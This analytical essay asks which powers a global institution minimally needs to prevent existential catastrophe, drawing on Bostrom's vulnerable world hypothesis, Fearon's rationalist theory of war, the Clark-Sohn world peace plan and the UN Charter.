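# What powers would a global institution need to prevent existential catastrophe, and no more?

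## The claim and the terms needed to test it

An existential catastrophe is the extinction of humanity or the permanent loss of most of its future potential. Nuclear war, engineered pandemics, extreme climate change and uncontrollable artificial intelligence are among the causes researchers discuss most, and no state can deal with any of them alone. People have therefore asked how much power an institution above the states would need. The most far-reaching proposal is world government, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government* entry defines as the union of all humankind under one common political authority. More limited proposals are about as old as the atomic bomb. In 1946, Albert Einstein called for a world government that would settle conflicts between nations by judicial decision and have sole control of offensive weapons. Almost no one in the current academic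 debate wants a world government built like a centralized state, but most liberal theorists want international institutions strong enough to limit what sovereign states may do.

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom listed what such institutions would have to be able to do. They would need to prevent conflicts between great powers, suppress arms races in weapons of mass destruction, and regulate both races to develop potentially ruinous technologies and the deployment of those technologies. They would also need to manage the worst tragedies of the commons, in which many users, each acting in their own interest, ruin something they share.

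He says the argument does not require the institutions to be able to make states cooperate on "a host of other issues". They also need not necessarily be able to do their work by fully legitimate means alone, since in theory a single dominant superpower could supply the capacity.

Bostrom says the required capacity "would include" the four items, so he does not claim that the list is complete. He also does not argue that each item is indispensable. This leaves open whether the four form a minimal set, one that is enough to prevent the catastrophes but would not be if any item were missing.

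### The argument behind the list

Bostrom pictures invention as drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Humanity has not drawn one yet, which he attributes to luck rather than careful policy. He hypothesizes that if technological development continues, it will eventually produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world has by then left what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition.

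That condition has three features. First, states have a limited capacity for preventive policing. They cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group to commit a seriously illegal act. Second, the world has a limited capacity for global governance. It has no reliable mechanism for solving coordination problems between states, especially where vital security interests are at stake. Third, human motives vary widely. Many actors pursue money, power or comfort, and a few, whom he calls the apocalyptic residual, would destroy civilization even if they suffered greatly for it.

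In principle the world could escape by changing any of these features, or by halting technology. Bostrom thinks a general halt is unrealistic and would itself be an existential catastrophe, because it would mean permanent stagnation. Changing motives does too little. He estimates that halving the number of people willing to commit mass murder would reduce the risk from technologies that put mass destruction in private hands by perhaps 5 or 10 per cent. The reasoning is that nobody knows how many such people it would take to devastate civilization with an unknown technology. It might be one or thousands, and each order of magnitude is about equally likely. Halving a number lowers it by only 0.3 of an order of magnitude, which is 10 per cent of the range if the uncertainty spans three orders and 5 per cent if it spans six.

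This leaves preventive policing and global governance. How much of each the world would need depends on the kind of vulnerability, and he distinguishes four.

Type 1 is the case Bostrom calls "easy nukes". In this hypothetical case, physicists discover in the 1930s that anyone can set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. Governments cannot remove those materials from the world, and deterrence fails against people who do not mind dying. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million is like this, which means more than 8,000 people in a world of eight billion. The remedy is severe preventive policing. He gives the example of a tag that everyone wears round the neck, with cameras and microphones whose feed is monitored by software in real time. Global governance would be needed because one state that declines to police its people, perhaps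 out of respect for a constitutional right to privacy, leaves every other state exposed.

In a Type 2a vulnerability, the danger comes from a few powerful actors with ordinary motives. Bostrom's example is "safe first strike", an imagined Cold War in which submarines are easy to track and missile launches are hard to detect, so whichever side fires first survives, and both sides know it. Better policing at home doesn't help and may make the problem worse, since the bloodiest wars between states have depended on the modern state's power to tax and conscript. Bostrom instead prescribes global governance. He also counts risky races as Type 2a. If the Manhattan Project's scientists had found a 1 per cent chance that a bomb would ignite the atmosphere, and had needed ten more years to settle the matter, fear of a German bomb might still have pushed them to test. Similarly, a race to build superintelligent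 AI could force the leading developer to choose between launching too early and losing the lead to someone less careful.

Type 2b involves a great many actors, none of whom can do much damage alone. In "worse global warming", the climate is several times more sensitive than in reality, and emissions heat the planet by 15 or 20 degrees instead of three. Everybody gains a little by polluting, and Bostrom guesses that saving less than 1 per cent of annual income would tempt half of humanity to act this way. Global governance is again the main remedy, because some states will leave the costly work to others. Intensive surveillance is mostly unnecessary, since emissions build up slowly and a government can punish polluters afterwards. Bostrom allows for exceptions, such as an invention that makes organized crime much easier to scale up.

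A Type 0 vulnerability is a matter of bad luck. For example, a physics experiment might set off a process that turns ordinary matter into "strange" matter and destroys the planet, even though every calculation had put the risk near zero. By definition, the people in charge of a Type 0 technology would go ahead even if they were perfectly coordinated, because they wrongly believe that the benefits exceed the harms. Neither policing nor global governance would correct that mistake. More caution might help, but only if less cautious actors do not then go ahead themselves. Bostrom claims that policing and global governance together would stabilize most vulnerabilities, and Type 0 is one reason he could not claim that they would stabilize all of them.

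The four capacities on the list mainly address Types 2a and 2b. Preventing great-power war, suppressing arms races and regulating technological races address 2a, where powerful actors have bad incentives, and managing the commons addresses 2b, where many actors do. Type 1 fits less neatly. In his section on global governance, Bostrom says it would be unacceptable for even one state to lack the machinery for controlling its citizens if a single malicious person could start a pandemic that kills billions. Someone would have to make that state comply, and since the list has no separate item for this, it has to come under regulating how dangerous technologies are deployed. This is the most intrusive demand in the argument because it concerns how a government treats its own people, and leaving it out would make the required institution look milder than it is.

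Bostrom regards the truth of the hypothesis as an open question, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He also does not say whether stronger surveillance and global governance would be good on balance. They could serve despots, or freeze political progress if a bad ideology captured a single world government, and he says almost nothing about how to weigh these dangers. He gives one reason in favour of stronger surveillance and governance, and its strength is roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true.

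### Two thresholds

Bostrom's hypothesis is about civilizational devastation, which he defines as an event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall in world GDP of more than half that lasts over a decade. Such an event would usually not be an existential catastrophe. Fifteen per cent is now about 1.2 billion people, and is more than double the share of the world's population killed by both world wars and the 1918 influenza combined. The Great Depression cut world output by an estimated 15 per cent or less, and most of the loss was recovered within a few years.

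He chooses the lower bar because he is asking whether leaving things as they are would turn out badly enough to outweigh reasonable objections to drastic measures. Somebody who values living in a sovereign state might still prefer a world government to a nuclear holocaust, whether or not the holocaust left survivors. That seems right, but the lower bar brings many more events within an institution's mandate, and an argument for the powers needed at one level does not establish which are needed at the other.

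A regional nuclear war shows how the extinction and devastation thresholds differ. Jebari and Adler (2025), in *The Time of Perils and a World System of Governance*, use the higher threshold, human extinction. They judge that terrorist attacks, insurgencies and small wars would not threaten it, and that even a nuclear exchange between India and Pakistan with their present arsenals would probably not cause a nuclear winter severe enough to do so. Yet about a fifth of humanity lives in those two countries, so a war that destroyed most of both countries would pass the 15 per cent mark without any deaths elsewhere. On this view, an institution with a mandate only to prevent extinction would have no grounds to intervene in such a war, while one with a mandate to prevent devastation might have to be able to stop it, and so would need some leverage over medium-sized powers as well as great ones.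 The GDP half of the definition widens the mandate further, since it covers disasters that kill comparatively few people.

So a power can be necessary at Bostrom's threshold but unnecessary at the higher one. The powers needed at the two thresholds differ less if devastation makes extinction or permanent decline more likely later, for example because a shattered world cannot cope with a second disaster. The strength of that link is uncertain and will differ between a war, a plague and a ruined climate. Bostrom's hypothesis also leaves out natural hazards such as asteroids. He thinks technological risks are probably larger, but concedes that the case for this is less clear at the lower threshold.

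### What "limited" can mean

People who favour a limited global institution may mean different things by "limited". Some want a narrow mandate, covering few subjects. Others would accept many subjects as long as the institution's authority is limited, so that no state has to obey a decision it voted against. Others want to limit its instruments, and would let it inspect but never send troops. Still others want to limit its reach, and object only if it can give orders to individuals rather than to governments.

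Capacity, the word in Bostrom's list, differs from all of these because it is the ability to bring about a result reliably, with or without the legal right to do so. A dominant superpower might have the capacity to stop an arms race but no mandate. An institution can also have the right without the capacity. Since 1945, Article 43 of the United Nations Charter has given the Security Council a right to armed forces, which members undertake to make available through special agreements, to be negotiated "as soon as possible". No state has ever concluded one, so the Council has never had these forces.

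Political scientists have tried to measure some of these things separately. Hooghe, Marks and colleagues (2017), in *International Authority*, define political authority as the power to make collective decisions based on a recognized obligation to obey. They distinguish it from sovereignty, because an organization can have authority over a state that keeps the legal right to leave. This definition suits the study of existing organizations but sets the bar too low for preventing catastrophe. Bostrom wants cooperation to hold even where states have strong incentives to defect from an agreement or refuse to sign it, and a state with the right to leave could withdraw from a ban on a black-ball technology whenever it chose.

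An organization can gain authority over its members in two ways. States may delegate decisions to an independent body, such as a secretariat or a court, or they may pool authority by deciding together under rules that let a majority outvote a minority. *From Scoring to Aggregation*, a chapter by Hooghe, Marks and colleagues (2017), uses a scoring system that shows how easily states can take back the authority they pool. A body scores 1 on its voting rule if states decide by simple majority, 0.66 if they need a supermajority, and 0.33 if they need unanimity. This score is then multiplied by weights for how binding the decisions are and whether governments must ratify them. If decisions bind only conditionally (0.75) and only the states that ratify them (0.5), the multiplier is 0.375. A supermajority rule then scores about 0.25, which is lower than the 0.33 for a body that needs unanimity but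 whose decisions bind every member outright.

*Delegation and pooling in international organizations* (Hooghe and Marks, 2014) found practically no correlation between delegation and pooling across 72 international organizations (r = 0.02). The Andean Community has a strong secretariat that can take member states to court, yet the governments keep their vetoes. In the International Maritime Organization (IMO), members vote by simple majority, but the staff of 300 mostly serves their committees. The table puts these two dimensions in a single separate column, authority, and compares five institutions on the four meanings of "limited".

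| Institution | Mandate | Authority | Instruments | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Security Council | Narrow: international peace and security | Strong over most members; none over the five with a veto | Sanctions; armed force that members lend | States, and people through national law |
| UN General Assembly | Broad: any matter within the Charter | Weak: recommendations, apart from the budget | Debate, studies, loss of vote for unpaid dues | States |
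| International Maritime Organization | Narrow: safety at sea and marine pollution | Fairly strong: majority votes, though conventions need ratification | A small staff that supports committees | States |
| South Asian Association for Regional Cooperation | Middling: technical cooperation and trade | None: consensus, and conventions bind only those that ratify | A secretariat with very little to do | States |
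| European Union | Broad | Strong: majority votes on many matters, and powerful independent bodies | Courts, money and fines; no army | States, firms and people directly |

The Security Council and the General Assembly belong to the same organization but have nearly opposite powers. Article 25 obliges every member of the United Nations to carry out the Council's decisions, while the Assembly can discuss a much wider range of subjects but has far less power to decide. A Council decision to impose sanctions or use force needs nine of fifteen votes, with all five permanent members concurring. The Council can therefore bind 188 of the 193 member states against their will, but it can never do so to the five permanent members, where the worst dangers lie.

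In practice, mandate and authority are somewhat related. Hooghe and Marks found that the broader an organization's range of policies, the more its members are willing to delegate and the less they are willing to pool. They argue that a government that can be outvoted on anything risks trouble at home over something its voters care about, so it keeps its veto. This is mildly encouraging for anyone designing an institution against catastrophe, because it suggests that states may accept binding votes more readily if the subjects are few. But the finding is a correlation across organizations, most of which handle trade, technical standards or regional affairs. In the same data, NATO and the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, which deal with security, score zero on pooling. Governments may care more about a mandate's subject than its breadth, and the subjects on Bostrom's list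 are the ones on which they guard their vetoes most closely.

Instruments need their own column because a legal text can omit them. An inspectorate with forty inspectors has a different power from one with four thousand, even if their treaties are identical. In *Measuring the Empowerment of International Organizations*, Heldt and Schmidtke (2017) divide an organization's power into its tasks, the scope of the issues it deals with, and its money and staff. They argue that earlier research had concentrated on tasks and scope, and had mostly assumed that resources were small and closely supervised. In their data on six large organizations over 65 years, resources varied both between organizations and over time.

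Preventive policing makes it urgent to distinguish institutions by their reach, meaning whether they can bind individuals directly or must act through states. EU law can bind people and firms directly, and they can rely on it in national courts. The Security Council normally reaches individuals by ordering states to act. Australia's *Charter of the United Nations Act 1945*, for example, allows the government to make regulations that carry out binding Council decisions, so long as these do not involve armed force. An institution that acts only through states can still transform people's lives, because it can require every government to watch them. Limiting reach therefore protects people less than it might seem to, unless the mandate also limits what the institution may demand of governments.

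### The test of necessity

When a set of powers makes a catastrophe unlikely, a power in that set is needed if and only if removing it alone would make the catastrophe likely again.

Many useful powers fail this test. Jebari and Adler describe a world governance system that would reduce wars, settle disputes with an authority people see as legitimate, and make international cooperation much easier. They expect it to lower the risk of extinction partly by building trust and by freeing some of the 2.4 trillion dollars the world spent on its armed forces in 2023. These may well be benefits, but they would be necessary only if extinction were still likely in a world that had prevented great-power war, controlled the dangerous technologies, and lacked only the extra trust and money.

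"Likely" also has to refer to a period of time. Jebari and Adler cite the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate that the risk of an existential catastrophe this century is one in six. If the risk per century stayed constant, the total risk over a thousand years would be 84 per cent, since the chance of surviving ten such centuries is five sixths to the tenth power. If an institution cut the risk to 1 per cent a century, the total over the same period would be just under 10 per cent. A power that guards against a rare danger may seem unnecessary over twenty years but prove necessary over two hundred.

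The test is hardest to apply when one power can substitute for another. For the "safe first strike" case, Bostrom suggests two ways to make sure that nobody rebuilds nuclear weapons after a ban. One is an inspection regime as intrusive as it has to be. The other is for the global institution to keep its own nuclear arsenal as a buffer against breakout, in which a state that had been complying suddenly rushes to build a forbidden weapon. If either would be enough, an institution with both could give up either one, but not both, so neither power passes the test. The test therefore has to remove one power at a time and start afresh after each removal, and the order of removal decides whether the institution ends up with inspectors or a nuclear arsenal. There may be several minimal sets of powers, all of them sufficient, and some much more frightening to live under than others.

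## Preventing war between great powers

The first item on Bostrom's list is preventing conflicts between great powers. What an institution would need to prevent them depends on why great powers fight. The usual explanation is anarchy, meaning that no authority above the states can punish them for using force. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, objected that anarchy explains why states are able to fight but not why they choose to. War destroys lives and resources on both sides, so both would do better to agree at the start to whatever settlement they reach at the end.

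### Why bargains fail

Suppose two states, A and B, have to divide something worth 100, such as a disputed province. If they fight, the winner takes all of it. A would win with a probability of 0.6, and the war would do each side damage equivalent to 10. On average, A would get 50 from a war (60 minus 10) and B would get 30 (40 minus 10). Any division that gives A between 50 and 70 is therefore better than war for both of them. The width of that range, 20, is the total damage the war would do to the two sides.

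Fearon's general proof needs three assumptions. The states know that there is some true probability of victory, even if they disagree about what it is. Their leaders like a guaranteed half of the stakes at least as much as an even chance of all or nothing. And the states can divide the stakes as finely as they like. He considers these assumptions fairly weak, so he asks what keeps rational leaders from finding or keeping a deal that both sides prefer to war. He leaves aside leaders who are irrational or who let their citizens bear the costs of war, though he thinks both matter a good deal in practice.

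One obstacle is that each side knows things about its own forces that the other does not. Suppose A still puts its chance of winning at 0.6, while B has a secret plan of attack and puts its own chance at 0.7. A wants at least 50 and B wants at least 60, so no division of 100 satisfies both. With these costs, the bargaining range disappears once the two estimates add up to more than 1.2.

Fearon's example is the war between Russia and Japan in 1904. Russian leaders were almost certain they could win, while the Japanese chief of staff put his side's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence and knew how much its army had improved, but it could not use this to get a better offer, because Russia had no reason to believe Japan's claims about its strength, and explaining the plan of attack would have weakened it.

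States can also hide how much they are willing to suffer. Suppose A thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that war would cost B 10, in which case B would let A have up to 70. There is a 20 per cent chance that war would cost B only 2, in which case B would fight rather than let A have more than 62. A can be sure of peace if it demands 62. If it demands 70, it has an 80 per cent chance of getting 70 and a 20 per cent chance of a war worth 50 to it. That averages 66, so A does better by demanding 70 and accepting the risk of war. B cannot remove the risk by announcing that its costs are low, because it would say so even if they were high. In July 1914 the German foreign secretary, Gottlieb von Jagow, discounted Russia's warnings in advance, predicting "some blustering in St. Petersburg".

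An institution could send inspectors to count weapons, which would correct some mistakes about military strength. But Fearon says he knows of no clear case in which leaders in a crisis lowered their estimate of their own chances of winning because the other side stood firm. Such cases should be common if private information about strength were often decisive, so many of these mistakes may come from poor reasoning that better data would not fix. Leaders do often revise their views of an opponent's willingness to fight, but no inspector can measure that, and a state has the same reason to exaggerate its resolve to a mediator as to its opponent. An institution would therefore also have to reduce what a state can gain by bluffing, either by making war a worse option or by removing it as an option.

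Even this would not guarantee peace. Gartzke (1999) argues in *War Is in the Error Term* that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and compares explaining a particular war to explaining why a tossed coin came up heads. If he is right, any institution can at most make wars between great powers rare.

### When the balance of power shifts

States can agree completely about their relative strength and still fight, because one of them cannot commit to keeping a deal. Fearon thinks the most important case is preventive war, in which a declining state attacks a rising one. The historian A. J. P. Taylor claimed that every war between great powers from 1848 to 1918 started this way.

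Suppose A and B now divide 100 every year for four years, and the winner of a war takes everything for all the years that remain. If they fight, each side still loses 10, once. A would win a war in the first year with probability 0.6, but A is growing, and from the second year on it would win with probability 0.9.

If B fights in the first year, it can expect 40 per cent of 400, less 10, which is 150. If it waits, A can offer it at most the whole 100 for the first year. After that, a war over the remaining three years would be worth only 10 per cent of 300, less 10, to B, so A has no reason to leave it more than 20. Waiting brings B at most 120, so it attacks at once.

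This leaves both sides worse off. If A could bind itself to give B 40 a year for all four years, B would get 160 rather than 150, and A would get 240 rather than 230. But both sides know that from the second year on, A could break its promise and take more. B attacks because it fears the peace it would have to accept once A is stronger, not because it fears that A will attack it later.

In 1914, German leaders had the same worry about Russia's growing power. Russia could have promised to restrain itself in the Balkans, where its policy threatened Austria-Hungary, but nobody could have enforced the promise, so it was not worth proposing. Fearon thinks this fear made Berlin more willing to risk war but did not cause the war on its own.

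To deal with this cause of war, an institution has to guarantee settlements after the balance of power has changed. In the example, if A's chance of winning rose only to 0.7, B could expect 80 from the later years and would wait. The tipping point is 0.8. So the guarantor has to add enough to B's side to keep A's chance below 0.8, but it does not have to be able to conquer A. B also has to believe that the help will come. Convincing B is probably harder, because B will need the help when A is strongest and helping is most dangerous.

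States can sometimes also avoid a preventive war by compensating rivals that would otherwise fall behind. In classical European diplomacy, a state that gained territory was expected to let its rivals make compensating gains, so that none of them fell far enough behind to want such a war. This works only if states can transfer the sources of their power, which they can do with a province but not with a growing population or a lead in science.

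Territory creates a similar problem when holding it makes a state stronger. Before the Winter War of 1939, Stalin wanted some tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland, apparently to defend Leningrad. The Finns refused, largely because they expected him to use the islands to demand more. An institution that persuades a state to give up strategic land must therefore protect what the state has left.

The advantage of striking first can also make a deal impossible to keep. Suppose A would win with a probability of 0.75 if it attacked first, but only 0.45 if B attacked first. To refrain from attacking, A needs 65 and B needs 45, which is more than there is to divide. Bostrom's "safe first strike" is an extreme case, and playing the game repeatedly does not help, since the loser may not survive to retaliate. Fearon doubts that the extreme case has occurred. Even in 1914, he argues, leaders had long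 lived at peace with the same weapons, and the fear of a first strike mostly made other quarrels harder to settle. An institution can help by warning states of an attack. The American disarmament proposal of 1962, which *Character and Mission of a United Nations Peace Force* (1965) examines, included observation posts at ports, railway centres and air bases to report on troop movements.

Fearon is least convinced by the third explanation, that some stakes are indivisible. The Franco-Prussian War, for example, began with a dispute over which prince should take the Spanish throne, which two princes could not share. But states can usually pay each other, trade one issue for another or draw lots. Powell (2006) goes further and argues that indivisible stakes are a commitment problem. Suppose two states draw lots for a stake worth 100, and A has a 60 per cent chance of winning all of it. Both sides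 do better on average than in a war. But if A loses the draw, it gets nothing and would rather fight, because a war is still worth 50 to it. The institution must therefore be able to make the loser of a lottery, or of a court case, accept the result.

### The Clark-Sohn plan

In *World Peace through World Law* (1958), the lawyers Grenville Clark and Louis Sohn tried to supply these things with as little world government as possible. Minimalists about world government would grant it only the powers needed to prevent war, while maximalists would add powers to secure justice and welfare. The minimalist idea had support in Congress by 1949, when a resolution with 111 sponsors called for a world federation with "definite and limited powers adequate to preserve peace" (quoted in Lopez-Claros, Dahl and Groff, *A History of Global Governance*, 2020).

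Clark and Sohn wrote their plan, which Baratta describes in *The Clark-Sohn Plan*, as a set of amendments to the United Nations Charter. All states would abolish their armed forces in stages over ten years, after which only a World Peace Force would have arms. The peoples of the world would elect the General Assembly, which would have the main responsibility for peace. An Executive Council answering to the Assembly would replace the Security Council, and no state would have a veto. World courts could try individuals, including heads of government. The organization would have a limited revenue of its own.

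The plan adds two bodies for political disputes, which the International Court of Justice cannot settle by applying existing law. A World Conciliation Board of five mediators would help the parties reach agreement. A World Equity Tribunal of 15 people, whom the Assembly would elect for life, could recommend a solution that seemed fair even if no law required it. If four-fifths of the Assembly accepted the recommendation, it would bind the parties, and the organization could enforce it with economic sanctions and finally with the Peace Force.

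During the First World War, the League to Enforce Peace, an American association with 300,000 members, proposed a less powerful institution, with a court for legal disputes and a council of conciliation for political ones. Member states would jointly use force against any member that went to war before submitting its case, but not to enforce the court's or the council's decision. The required delay would give states time to find a bargain and make surprise attacks harder. But a declining state loses by waiting, so the delay would do nothing about the main cause of preventive war and might even help the rising state.

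Clark and Sohn also tried to keep any great power from taking control of the Peace Force. *Character and Mission of a United Nations Peace Force* proposed that no country supply more than 3 per cent of the force's members. The force would then have to recruit from at least 34 countries, and the twelve most populous could together supply at most 36 per cent of its members. Citizens of those twelve, which included the United States, the Soviet Union and China, could not serve in its top command, and it could have no bases on their territory. Sohn later suggested stationing it in places such as Iceland, Malta, Cyprus and Ceylon.

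### What force could coerce a great power

In *Strategic Problems of an International Armed Force* (1963), the economist and strategist Thomas Schelling considered how such a force would operate, and did not expect much success in finding an ideal strategy for it. He noted that individual great powers already struggled to find one, even though they were used to a world of competing armies. In a chapter published the following year, he argued that any force that was more than ceremonial would need a strategy, and that choosing it would become a central concern of world politics.

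A world force's most important plan would be for a war against a member. Schelling pointed out that NATO could not acknowledge or plan for some contingencies because they were too sensitive among its own members. A world force would have to plan against governments whose citizens served in it and whose taxes paid for it. Without such plans it would be unready, but making them would give the target good reason to treat it as an enemy.

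Schelling also left open who would command the force. He imagined a political authority so distrustful of its commanders that it had its generals command on alternate days, as the Roman senate did during Hannibal's invasion. Sohn proposed a committee of five or seven commanders, preferably all from small countries, to prevent a military hero from taking over. *Character and Mission of a United Nations Peace Force* objects that Sohn gave no evidence that a committee can command an army, or that small countries would have enough people with the experience to run such a force.

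The location of the bases poses a similar choice. A force based on an island is hard for a great power to seize, but the force would have to cross the sea and invade to coerce one. Schelling suggested basing the force inside the larger industrial countries instead. It would then already be where it was needed, but the host could more easily surround it. Bloomfield (1963), in the *Foreword* to the journal issue containing Schelling's article, listed command and location among the questions that might be decisive, because both affect whether a single country could take control.

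The need for military supplies may extend the institution's powers further than its designers intend. A force that no state can challenge must not depend on any state's factories. *Character and Mission of a United Nations Peace Force* concludes that the world authority would need control over industrial facilities, contracts and patents relevant to making war, even if states nominally kept them. In a modern economy this covers a great deal of industry, so an institution meant only to prevent war would also have to make decisions about industry.

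Minimalists reply that the force would rarely have to fight. Baratta expects that a world authority would use force no more often than democratic states do at home, and that police powers would be enough, because the courts would punish guilty individuals rather than whole nations. This has some merit, since a head of government who faces trial risks something personally, and a court can convict an official without bombing a city. But police would still have to arrest the official. In *Erewhon or Lilliput?* (1963), Hoffmann cites the political scientist Inis Claude's point that a world government facing a rebel group would be more like a national government facing a minority than one facing a single troublemaker. If the population and police of a great power protect their leader, the arrest becomes a civil war on a continental scale.

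Nuclear weapons make coercion harder still. Hoffmann thought that the other powers could no longer restrain one that misbehaved by combining against it if it had weapons of mass destruction. A world force could therefore dominate the great powers only if they had willingly disarmed first.

Bargaining theory gives the great powers a reason to refuse. During the ten years of disarmament, the world authority is the rising power and every great power is a declining one. As Bloomfield noted, Western disarmament policy in the early 1960s called for an authority that, by the end of the process, no state could challenge. The great powers would have to trust it to keep to its limited mandate once nobody could force it to. The institution therefore has the same commitment problem as A. A narrow mandate reduces what the great powers stand to lose, but only if they believe it will stay narrow.

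Nuclear disarmament would also remove a deterrent that may now be keeping the peace. The bargaining range is as wide as the combined costs of war. In the four-year example, if war cost B 70 instead of 10, attacking in the first year would be worth only 90 to it, so it would rather take the 100 and wait. Nuclear weapons raise the cost of war far above this. An institution that abolished them would make war less destructive but would also narrow the range, and it would have to make up the difference with its own guarantee. Whether deterrence is enough without an institution depends on how long it has to last. If it had even a 0.5 per cent chance of failing each year, it would more likely than not fail within 139 years, and that failure could itself be an existential catastrophe.

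Writing soon after the Cuban missile crisis, Hoffmann gave another reason for caution about formal arrangements, arguing that breaking an informal restraint is less likely to cause a crisis than breaking a law. Informal restraint may well be better for handling small provocations, but it does not help a declining state that needs assurance about what a much stronger rival will do years later.

### Whether peace needs justice

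Maximalists thought that plans like Clark and Sohn's asked for too little. Their leading group was the Committee to Frame a World Constitution. Its members began planning it soon after Hiroshima, under Robert Hutchins of the University of Chicago, and it published its draft constitution in 1948. Three of its members, Adler, Borgese and Tugwell (1946), explained their objections in a radio discussion, *The Making of World Government*.

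Mortimer Adler granted that a world government meant only to prevent war might come into being, but said it could not last. He argued that peace consists essentially of justice and human well-being, and that the absence of war is only its outward form. Giuseppe Borgese thought such a government would at best be a police state without justice. Rexford Tugwell wanted a world government to have a body for economic planning. He claimed that a government with broad powers would be easier to create than a limited one, because it would give people what they wanted most.

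Adler also argued against giving a world government only the atomic weapons. If states kept their other armed forces, he said, they would also keep their foreign offices and foreign policies, and the world would be back to the United Nations. This argument does not apply to Clark and Sohn, who would abolish all national armed forces. Tugwell's claim is weak. Adler mentioned that Massachusetts had just voted nine to one for world government, but those voters were approving an idea, and their vote does not show that they would have accepted a planning body with power over their incomes. Clark worried that states would not create an adequate authority unless they could agree on well-defined powers to give up.

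The claim that a peace without justice cannot last is harder to answer. Before the Second World War, the historian E. H. Carr asked how an order that forbids war can allow change, when states have often used war to revise settlements they no longer accept. *Can We Prevent Future Wars?* (1944), an American Historical Association pamphlet for American soldiers, similarly argued that courts can settle claims under existing law, but relations between countries may need to change, and there must be a peaceful way to change them.

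A simple bargaining example supports Carr. Suppose state A has 60 of a disputed 100, and its chance of winning a war over the whole amount rises to 0.9. If A would lose 10 by fighting, war is worth 80 to it, more than the 60 it has. Preventing war then requires either giving A a larger share or restraining it for as long as it stays strong.

A body like the Equity Tribunal can help with this, up to a point. In the four-year example, A's war in the second year would be worth 90 per cent of 300, less 10, or 260. A would therefore accept an award that left B with as much as 40 for the last three years, instead of the 20 that A would offer without the tribunal. B could then expect up to 140 from waiting, but it can still expect 150 from attacking, so it attacks. No tribunal can prevent this through its choice of award alone, because any award that A would accept freely is too small for B, so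 somebody has to be able to make A accept less than it could win by fighting.

The example also shows that peaceful change need not be just. The awards that keep A peaceful give it more because it is stronger, whether or not it deserves more. An institution that also pursues justice will sometimes have to award the strong less, which takes more force. Maximalists can answer that people more readily obey an order they think is fair, so justice would reduce the force needed elsewhere. This is plausible for citizens of a single country who share some idea of fairness, but less clear for rival great powers, who usually disagree about what settlement would be fair.

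The jurist Hans Kelsen, whom the Chicago committee invited to comment on its draft before publication, rejected it on related grounds. He thought a world state was desirable, but in *Peace through Law* (1944) he had called world peace a much more important task than choosing between democracy and autocracy or between capitalism and socialism. He thought no essential social progress was possible until an international organization effectively prevented war. Rosenboim (2025), in *Law, peace, and world order*, identifies two main differences between Kelsen and the committee. The committee based its constitution on natural law, meaning principles supposed to hold whether or not anyone has enacted them, while Kelsen accepted only positive law, which people make through recognized procedures. He also thought a constitution could organize an existing international legal order but not create one.

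Kelsen's position gives minimalists their best reply. States that disagree about justice can still accept a court's procedure, just as political opponents within a country accept its courts. Requiring states to agree first on what justice demands would delay peace, perhaps forever. But Kelsen does not show that the procedure would survive a long series of decisions that one great power thought unfair, and Adler may be right on that question.

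Einstein's position lay between the two camps. In a 1945 *Atlantic* article, he wanted a world government to have power over military matters and one other power, to intervene in countries where a minority oppresses a majority. He argued that such oppression creates instability that leads to war. A general power to intervene against oppression fails the test of necessity. Many oppressive governments have lasted for decades without causing a war between great powers, and a power to keep outside states from joining a civil war on opposite sides would deal with most of the danger. Intervening would also be dangerous if the oppressive government ruled a great power.

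Clark and Sohn's plan nevertheless requires something close to what Einstein wanted. Individual voters elect the representatives in its General Assembly, and Baratta acknowledges that the scheme presumes world democracy on questions of peace and security. A one-party state would have to allow free elections to the Assembly, including for candidates who opposed its foreign policy. Membership would therefore require a large change in how the state governs, although the plan is presented only as a way to prevent war. Letting governments appoint the delegates would remove this requirement, but the Assembly would then have a much weaker claim to speak for the people it binds.

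### The Charter as built

The League of Nations required the agreement of every member represented at a meeting for most decisions. The UN Charter limited the veto to the Security Council's five permanent members, and even they must abstain when the Council votes on the peaceful settlement of a dispute they are party to. Tugwell pointed out that the US and Russian governments had both supported the veto.

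Lopez-Claros and colleagues call the veto a fundamental flaw because it undermines the UN's democratic legitimacy. For preventing great-power war, its more serious fault is that the rising state's neighbours know the Council will never act against that state if it is a permanent member. A sensible defence of the veto is that a Council decision to attack a permanent member could start the kind of war the Council exists to prevent. Abolishing the veto might also change less than its critics hope. Hoffmann could imagine the United States supporting a force that stood between two sides in a local conflict, but not a collective expedition against one of its allies.

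Article 43's promise of armed forces also failed. According to Bloomfield, the Charter's drafters expected the great powers to supply the Council's forces. Instead, the UN came to use lightly armed forces from smaller countries, first sending them to Egypt after the Suez crisis of 1956. Such forces can separate small armies that have agreed to stop fighting, but they cannot deter a great power. Even the Congo operation, which began in 1960, nearly bankrupted the UN. That is a good argument for giving the institution independent revenue, as Clark and Sohn proposed, because a guarantee is worth little if members can end it by not paying.

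| What prevents a settlement | What an institution must supply | Clark-Sohn plan | UN Charter |
|---|---|---|---|
| States misjudge each other's strength or resolve | Information, and less to gain from bluffing | No national armed forces after ten years; five conciliators | Mediation; no limits on the great powers' forces |
| A rising state cannot bind itself | A guarantee that still holds when that state is strong | World Peace Force; no veto | A veto for five states; the Article 43 forces never existed |
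| Striking first pays | Warning, or the removal of suitable weapons | No national armed forces after ten years | No standing system for the great powers |
| The stakes are hard to divide, or the law gives no answer | A decision that binds the loser | Equity Tribunal, with a four-fifths vote of the Assembly | Recommendations, or a court if the parties consent |

The Charter is weakest in its powers to provide guarantees and make binding decisions. Great powers have also been least willing to give these up, and more mediation cannot replace them.

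### Which powers the task needs

To prevent war between great powers, an institution needs the power to make binding settlements of their disputes and to revise old settlements. It needs a guarantee that works even against the strongest state, so that state cannot have a veto over it. It also needs the power to inspect, because disarmament and promises of warning are worth little without inspection. Finally, it needs enough money and supplies to maintain the guarantee when a great power objects. It does not need Tugwell's economic planning or a general right to correct oppression.

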